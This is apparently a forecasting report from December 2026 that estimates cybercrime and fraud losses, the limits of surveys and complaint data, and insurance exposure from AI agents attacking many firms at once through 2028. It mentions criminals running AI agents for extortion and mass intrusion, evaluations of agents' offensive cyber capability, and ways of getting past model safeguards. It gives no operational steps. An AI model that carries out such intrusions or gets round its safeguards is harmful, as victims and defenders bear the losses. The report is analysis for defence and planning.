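The average loss rose by about 11% for both purchase and investment scams, but the overall average fell by 15% because the mix of scams changed. Purchase scams, in which someone pays for goods that never arrive, cost each victim little and became a much larger share of cases. Invoice fraud and impersonation, which tend to cost more, became less common.

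The trend is also harder to interpret because banks record an investment scam when they confirm it, which can be years after the first payment. Some of the losses recorded in 2025 therefore came from scams that began well before then.

### Ransomware payments

Ransomware complaints to the FBI rose from 2,825 in 2023 to 3,611 in 2025. Over the same period, the average reported loss fell from $21,100 to $4,000, then rose to $9,000. These averages are far below victims' actual losses, because the figures normally leave out lost business, staff time and replacement equipment, and some victims report no loss. For comparison, the hacker who used Claude Code in 2025 demanded at least $75,000 from each victim.

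Ransom payments vary just as much. Coveware, a company that negotiates with ransomware gangs, reported an average payment of about $1.13 million in the second quarter of 2025 and $377,000 in the third. The median, which a few very large payments would barely affect, also fell, from $400,000 to $140,000, but two quarters are too few to show a trend. Payments could have fallen because gangs attacked smaller companies or because large companies refused to pay.

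### Why the totals are unreliable

Surveys estimate total losses poorly when a few victims lose far more than the rest. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*, point out that if 1,000 respondents represent 200 million people, each dollar of reported loss adds $200,000 to the national estimate, so one person who claims to have lost $50,000 adds $10 billion. In a 2006 survey of identity theft, the FTC discarded two implausible answers that would have added $37.3 billion and roughly tripled the total. The agency's estimates of identity theft were $47 billion in 2004, $15.6 billion in 2006 and $54 billion in 2008, and the crime itself is unlikely to have changed that much.

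Florêncio and Herley argue that mistakes push such estimates upwards, because people can exaggerate a loss without limit but can't report less than zero. Victims may also be more willing than others to answer a survey about crime. But a survey can easily come out too low even if everyone tells the truth. In their example of American wealth, the richest 0.01% of households hold about 11% of the total, and a survey of 1,000 households has a one in ten chance of including any of them. Most such surveys will therefore miss these households and underestimate total wealth, while a few will include one and greatly overestimate it.

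Figures based on complaints to the authorities avoid this kind of extrapolation, but they leave out victims who don't complain. The FTC estimates that older Americans actually lost between $13.3 billion and $119.5 billion in 2025, compared with the $3 billion they reported. The range is wide because, as the agency says in a passage that Novak quotes, the extent of under-reporting "particularly when losses are high, is not well understood".

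Whether victims report large losses more often than small ones matters a great deal when losses of $100,000 or more make up 70% of the reported money. If older victims report one loss in 20 whatever its size, their true total is $60 billion. If they report half of the large losses and one in 20 of the rest, the total is about $22 billion, and large losses make up only 19% of it. Under-reporting can therefore distort how concentrated losses appear, as well as their total. *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* puts the true cost of online crime in 2025 at over seven times what people reported to the FBI, an estimate that is only as reliable as its assumption about which victims don't report.

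Heavy tails also make it hard to tell whether data breaches are getting bigger, since one giant breach can make a single year look like the start of a trend. In *Hype and Heavy Tails* (2015), Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest tested ten years of American breaches and found that neither their size nor their frequency had increased. The apparent growth was consistent with chance in such uneven data. The test was done long before AI agents, so it doesn't cover current breaches, but the same caution applies to reading a trend into this autumn's largest cases.

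### Costs beyond the stolen money

Criminals' takings are only part of the cost of cybercrime. *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (Anderson et al., 2012) separates them from indirect costs and spending on defence. For crimes that exist only because of computers, it suggests these other costs might be about ten times the takings. The 2019 update found little change in the overall picture.

The time victims lose depends more on the number of frauds than on the amount stolen. Assuming British cardholders spend two hours sorting out each fraud, they lost 3.6 million hours in 2016 and 7.6 million in 2025, even though thieves took slightly less money in 2025. Banks normally refund the £158 but don't compensate cardholders for their time. Statistics that count only stolen money will therefore miss much of the harm from cheap attempts that each take a small amount.

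### When one flaw exposes everyone

Insurance works best when losses are independent, meaning that one customer's loss doesn't make another's more or less likely. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1% chance per year of a $100,000 claim. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If the claims are independent, the standard deviation is about $1 million, and the insurer will almost never pay more than $14 million in a year.

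If all 10,000 companies depend on one supplier and the whole risk comes from an attack on it, the expected cost is still $10 million a year. But the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the remaining year. Collecting $1 billion from premiums of $12 million a year would take 83 years.

Even a weak connection between customers matters. For n customers whose losses each have standard deviation σ, and where any two losses have correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the average loss is

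σ × √((1 − ρ)/n + ρ)

Adding customers shrinks the first term but not the second. In the example, a correlation of 0.01 raises the standard deviation of the insurer's total cost from $1 million to $10 million.

Heavy tails weaken the benefit an insurer gets from having many customers, even when losses are independent. Having a hundred times as many customers reduces the typical error in the average loss by 90% when losses are ordinary, but by only about a third when they follow a Pareto law with an exponent of 1.1. Insurers also had little data for a long time. Florêncio and Herley quote an executive at the insurer Chubb who said in 2010 that the industry had "no expected loss data and no financial impact data".

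One intrusion can harm many organisations by disrupting their business or exposing their data. A 2025 attack stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that assesses major incidents, estimated that the attack cost the British economy £1.9 billion and affected more than 5,000 organisations, including suppliers that had not themselves been hacked. A break-in at one supplier can also expose the data of the firms it serves, and breaches of this kind have risen sharply in Japan.

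AI agents could also cause many losses at once by trying the same flaw on every company that has it. When a skilled person had to carry out each intrusion, a gang could attack only a few of those companies before the rest installed a fix. The Cairn hacker's agents tried more than 1,200 sites in about three weeks. If 500 of an insurer's customers use the same vulnerable program, claims that might once have been spread over years could arrive in the same month, even if the total number of successful attacks stayed the same.

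An insurer can protect itself by limiting what it pays for any single event, buying reinsurance (insurance for insurers) or not taking on too many customers that share a supplier. The last is difficult when most companies use the same few cloud services. Payout limits are easier to impose, but they leave customers with the risk. A policy that excludes widespread attacks pays out when an intruder singles out one company, but not when an agent uses one flaw against every company that has it.

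## A forecast for agent-run fraud and intrusion to the end of 2028

Insurers, companies and governments have to plan now for what AI agents may do over the next two years. Cheaper attempts don't by themselves imply much larger losses. The argument for a large change needs four premises:

1. The cost per attempt keeps falling.
2. The success rate falls more slowly than the cost.
3. Monetisation becomes cheaper too.
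4. Many defenders adapt more slowly than attackers.

### How well the premises hold up

The first premise seems sound for a fixed level of skill, because open-weight models catch up with the best closed ones within months and often cost much less. But attackers may need more skill as defences improve. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that each tenfold increase in computing brought roughly the same improvement on simulated networks. An attacker who has to get further into a better-protected network could therefore pay more per attempt even as prices fall.

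Safeguards can also make attempts more expensive. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) found that models gave criminals limited useful information unless they knew advanced ways around the safeguards. But the researchers tested advice, whereas an agent does the work itself. The maker of an open-weight model also can't stop people from removing its safeguards.

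The second premise concerns the ratio of cost per attempt to success rate. If the cost per attempt falls to a tenth and the success rate halves, each success costs a fifth as much as before. If the success rate instead falls to a twentieth, each success costs twice as much. The success rate could fall that far if defenders fix most of the easy flaws. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, quotes Richard Horne of the NCSC as saying that major technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update. The Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand in one month. These fixes protect only the organisations that install them, so the second premise partly depends on the fourth.

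The third premise has the least evidence, since nobody has shown that automation makes laundering cheaper. Suppose a victim pays $20,000, the attempts cost $1,680 per paying victim and a launderer keeps 60% of the payment. The attacker makes $6,320. Free attempts would raise this to $8,000, while halving the launderer's share to 30% would raise it to $12,320.

The NCSC disputes the fourth premise. According to Martin, it says in its annual review that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", because they control their own systems and can monitor and change them. The British government has tested AI on its own networks and found hundreds of possible security problems, some of them critical. It is also spending £70 million on a centre to find flaws across the economy and £60 million on the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national network of defensive AI agents. But the NCSC also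 says that defenders could fail to use their advantage. A small shop with no security staff will benefit only if its software supplier or web host does the security work for it.

The third premise matters most to the forecast for stolen money, because an attacker who can't launder more money gains little from breaking into more companies. The fourth matters more to the forecast for disruption, because a company that refuses to pay a ransom still has to rebuild its systems, and a saboteur has nothing to launder.

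### How quickly agents are improving

AISI measures progress by how long a human expert would need to do the hacking tasks that models can complete. Its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated that this time doubled roughly every eight months, and called that an upper bound on the doubling time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend implied.

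Two other groups have produced similar figures. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. Lyptus tested ten security professionals for comparison. Results for general software tasks from METR, a research organisation, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months.

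The table extends each trend over the 25 months from December 2026 to the end of 2028.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 9-fold |
| Lyptus Research | 5.7 months | 21-fold |
| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 40-fold |
| METR, software tasks | 4.2 months | 62-fold |

AISI warns that its curve is not a prediction. Only six tasks in its task set are eight hours or longer, and the longest is 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, so the set can no longer measure the best models. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, which keeps models comparable but understates what an attacker with a larger token budget could do. But the result doesn't depend on any single model, since the February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one is left out.

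Capability can also jump between releases. A later version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. It also became the first model to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Neither network had active defenders.

Agents' ability to complete longer tasks matters for attacks on well-protected companies, which may take weeks of expert work, but it matters little to someone who breaks into neglected shopping sites at $4 an attempt. The trend in task length therefore better predicts which large targets agents will be able to reach than how many small ones they will attack.

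### What officials expect

*Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026) is the NCSC's assessment of the threat to 2028. In its annual review, the agency calls it "highly likely" that attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure by 2028, according to Constantin's *NCSC annual review* (2026). British intelligence analysts use that term for a probability of 80% to 90%. The agency gives the same odds that China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in cyber operations by then. Horne had forecast in June that by 2028 attackers would likely use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology across the same infrastructure, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*.

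These forecasts will be hard to score because investigators often can't tell whether an attacker used AI, and "routinely" has no agreed threshold. Horne's warning in November of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents within months is easier to check. Martin reported at the time that experts hadn't yet seen exploitation rise along with the number of flaws found. Three weeks later, the NCSC announced a marked rise in attacks using AI.

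*Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026) forecasts that between 2026 and 2028, sellers will package AI into services that adapt published attacks and guide customers through a break-in, much as sellers of phishing kits already supply ready-made fake login pages. The number of capable attackers would then depend on what sellers offer, and ordinary criminals wouldn't need to become expert hackers or get good at using AI themselves.

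### Models that multiply the risks

Researchers led by the organisation SaferAI tried to put numbers on the danger in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They built models of nine kinds of attack, from simple phishing to espionage by states. In each one,

expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × loss per success

The researchers compare logarithms to work out how much each factor contributes to an increase in expected loss. If AI quadruples the number of attackers and doubles their chance of success, the expected loss rises eightfold. The extra attackers account for log 4/log 8, or two-thirds, of the increase.

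With the AI of late 2025, the estimated loss rose in seven of the nine models, and it rose most for phishing. In the models, ransomware attacks on small firms became more common and succeeded more often, while those on large firms changed much less. No single factor dominated across the models, and the number of attempts per attacker was not the largest factor in any of them. The reasons given included the risk of arrest and a shortage of infrastructure, but that reasoning looks doubtful after the Cairn campaign.

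The estimates came mostly from a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, playing five imaginary experts. Nine human experts also estimated the figures for the model of ransomware attacks on small firms. Their estimates gave an increase in total losses that was in places more than ten times the language model's, and they became more heavy-tailed as the assumed AI got better. In the two models where losses fell, the language model had given narrower ranges than the original data supported, which cut off some of the largest losses and lowered the average.

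Multiplying makes such errors worse. If each of the four factors could be wrong by a factor of two, the product could be wrong by a factor of 16 in either direction. The researchers call their results illustrative and say nobody should read them as a forecast. The models are more useful for helping two people who expect very different losses find out which factor they disagree about.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

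In January 2024, the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat* said that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of attacks over the next two years. The UK's official annual Cyber Security Breaches Survey gives little support for the predicted increase in volume. According to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*, 43% of businesses had a breach or attack in the 2025/26 edition, about the same as in the previous edition. However, the share that lost revenue or share value rose to 5%. NCC Group's *News Reaction* (2026) also says that breach levels may have stabilised.

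The survey counts a business once however many times attackers tried it, so attempts could have increased without changing the 43%. The survey was also too early to capture the surge in autumn 2026. The forecast therefore remains unproven, but the survey doesn't show it was wrong.

The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, from May 2025, predicted that most criminals would use commercial and open models to improve existing methods, and the known campaigns fit this well. It also predicted a "digital divide" between organisations that keep pace with attackers and a large number that don't. Verizon found that organisations completely fixed a smaller share of known exploited flaws than a year earlier, which is consistent with this prediction, though an average can't show whether the gap is widening.

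The same assessment called fully automated advanced attacks "unlikely" before 2027, which means a probability of about 25% to 35%. GPT-6.2 Astra's success on Zero Energy suggests the NCSC underestimated how quickly the capability would arrive, even allowing for the favourable test conditions. It is still unknown whether criminals have carried out such an attack on a well-defended company.

AISI's eight-month doubling time was also too long, though AISI had allowed for this by calling it an upper bound. So the clearest misses were forecasts that underestimated what AI could do. The prediction about the harm from attacks has much weaker support.

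Forecasts of fraud losses depend on which losses they include. In November 2024, the payments company ACI Worldwide and the research firm GlobalData projected that scams in which victims approve the payment would cost $7.6 billion by 2028 in six countries, including the United States, Britain and India (cited by Satyam and colleagues). Americans alone reported $8.65 billion in investment fraud losses to the FBI for 2025, but about 85% of that involved cryptocurrency, which a projection about bank payments may not include.

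### Three possible outcomes

**More attempts, stable losses.** Attempts could multiply while total losses stay level, roughly as happened with spam. If agents make ten times as many attempts, the average loss per attempt must fall to a tenth. That requires defences that protect many people at once, as mail companies' filters do. Web hosts could fix flaws on all their customers' sites, and banks could stop more payments. A fixed supply of mule accounts would also limit the thefts that depend on them. Even if losses stayed level, defenders would have to pay for the extra protection.

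**Many more small victims** are likely if small organisations stay slow to fix flaws and criminals can launder a large number of modest sums. The SaferAI models support this forecast for ransomware. The FBI's figures on investment fraud already show part of this pattern, with more complaints and a smaller average loss in 2025 than in 2024. Figures in *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) show the same for cryptocurrency investment scams alone, although the average loss was still large, at about $117,000.

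**Rare, very large losses that hit many organisations together** require a flaw in widely used software or a shared supplier, slow repair, and an attacker willing to use the flaw everywhere at once. Extreme losses were growing before agents became capable. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites the International Monetary Fund's 2024 finding that their size had quadrupled since 2017. Two years without a disaster would reveal little about the risk, because the chance of two such years in a row is 90% if the yearly risk is 5%, and still 64% if it is 20%.

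The third outcome could accompany either of the others. Ordinary phishing will probably follow the first outcome, because a few large mail companies and banks can respond for everyone. Intrusions into small organisations seem more likely to follow the second, though many attacks may disrupt the victim without making the attacker much money.

### Ten forecasts

The probabilities below are this report's own judgements as of December 5, 2026. Some of the data for 2028 will appear in early 2029.

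| Forecast | Probability | What will settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The NCSC receives at least 2,750 reports of attacks in the year to August 2028 (1,831 in the year to August 2026) | 65% | NCSC Annual Review 2028 |
| At least 50% of UK businesses, most of which are small, report a breach or attack in the 2027/28 survey (43% in 2025/26) | 35% | Cyber Security Breaches Survey |
| Americans report at least $30 billion in losses to online crime for 2028 ($20.9 billion in 2025) | 75% | FBI's IC3 Annual Report |
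| The median reported fraud loss in the United States is lower in 2028 than in 2025 | 45% | FTC's Consumer Sentinel data |
| Phone calls are the contact method in at least 22% of American fraud reports for 2028 (17% in 2025) | 35% | FTC's Consumer Sentinel data |
| By the end of 2028, AISI reports that a model has completed Zero Energy at a median cost of $17 or less ($168 in December 2026) | 60% | AISI's published tests |
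| Organisations fully fix at least 38% of the flaws on the US government's list of those under attack (26% in the 2026 edition) | 30% | Verizon's 2028 Data Breach Investigations Report |
| By the end of 2028, the UK passes a law making software companies liable for breaches caused by insecure products | 10% | The UK's official record of legislation |
| Cyber insurance prices rise by at least 10% from a year earlier in some quarter of 2028 | 50% | Marsh's Global Insurance Market Index |
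| One cyber incident in 2027 or 2028 costs the British economy more than £1.9 billion | 35% | The Cyber Monitoring Centre's estimates |

The first forecast is higher than the second because the two sources count different things. If agents attacked the same companies more often, the NCSC would receive more reports, but the share of businesses with a breach would not necessarily rise. A survey also misses attacks that businesses don't notice.

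Reported American losses would have to grow by about 13% a year to reach $30 billion, much less than the 32% growth in investment fraud losses in 2025. The median loss is harder to predict. Cheap attempts should lower the median by adding many small losses, but inflation and more persuasive scams could raise it, and people may not report small losses.

No public data series records whether the caller in a phone scam is a person or a program, so the share of fraud that starts by phone has to be used as an indirect measure of automated voice scams. Software makes conversation cheaper, which gives scammers a reason to return to the phone. But texts and social media also work well for them, and software can hold conversations there just as easily.

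The price of an agent intrusion will probably fall by more than 90% by the end of 2028. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy already cost $50, and on easy tasks an open-weight model was about 45 times cheaper than a closed one of similar reliability. The probability of this forecast is no higher than 60% mainly because AISI may replace the test or stop publishing prices.

AI can shorten repair times by helping organisations fix flaws, but it can also lengthen them by finding more flaws to fix. The Verizon figure also covers many organisations that are slow to install updates. To count as a success, repair times would only have to return to their level in the edition before last year's decline.

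The British government had only promised to consult on software liability by November 2026, and a consultation can easily take a year before anyone drafts a law. A very costly attack could speed this up. It could also make insurers raise prices or exclude widespread attacks from their policies. Prices are easier to follow than exclusions, which no comparable public index tracks.

There is also no reliable public data series on what criminals pay to launder money, even though the forecast for stolen money depends most on the third premise. Court cases and launderers' advertised fees will have to serve as rough evidence.

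Readers can score the forecasts by counting each event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't, subtracting the forecast probability, and averaging the squares of the differences. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time would score 0.25. If the probabilities above are well judged, their expected score is about 0.21, only slightly better.
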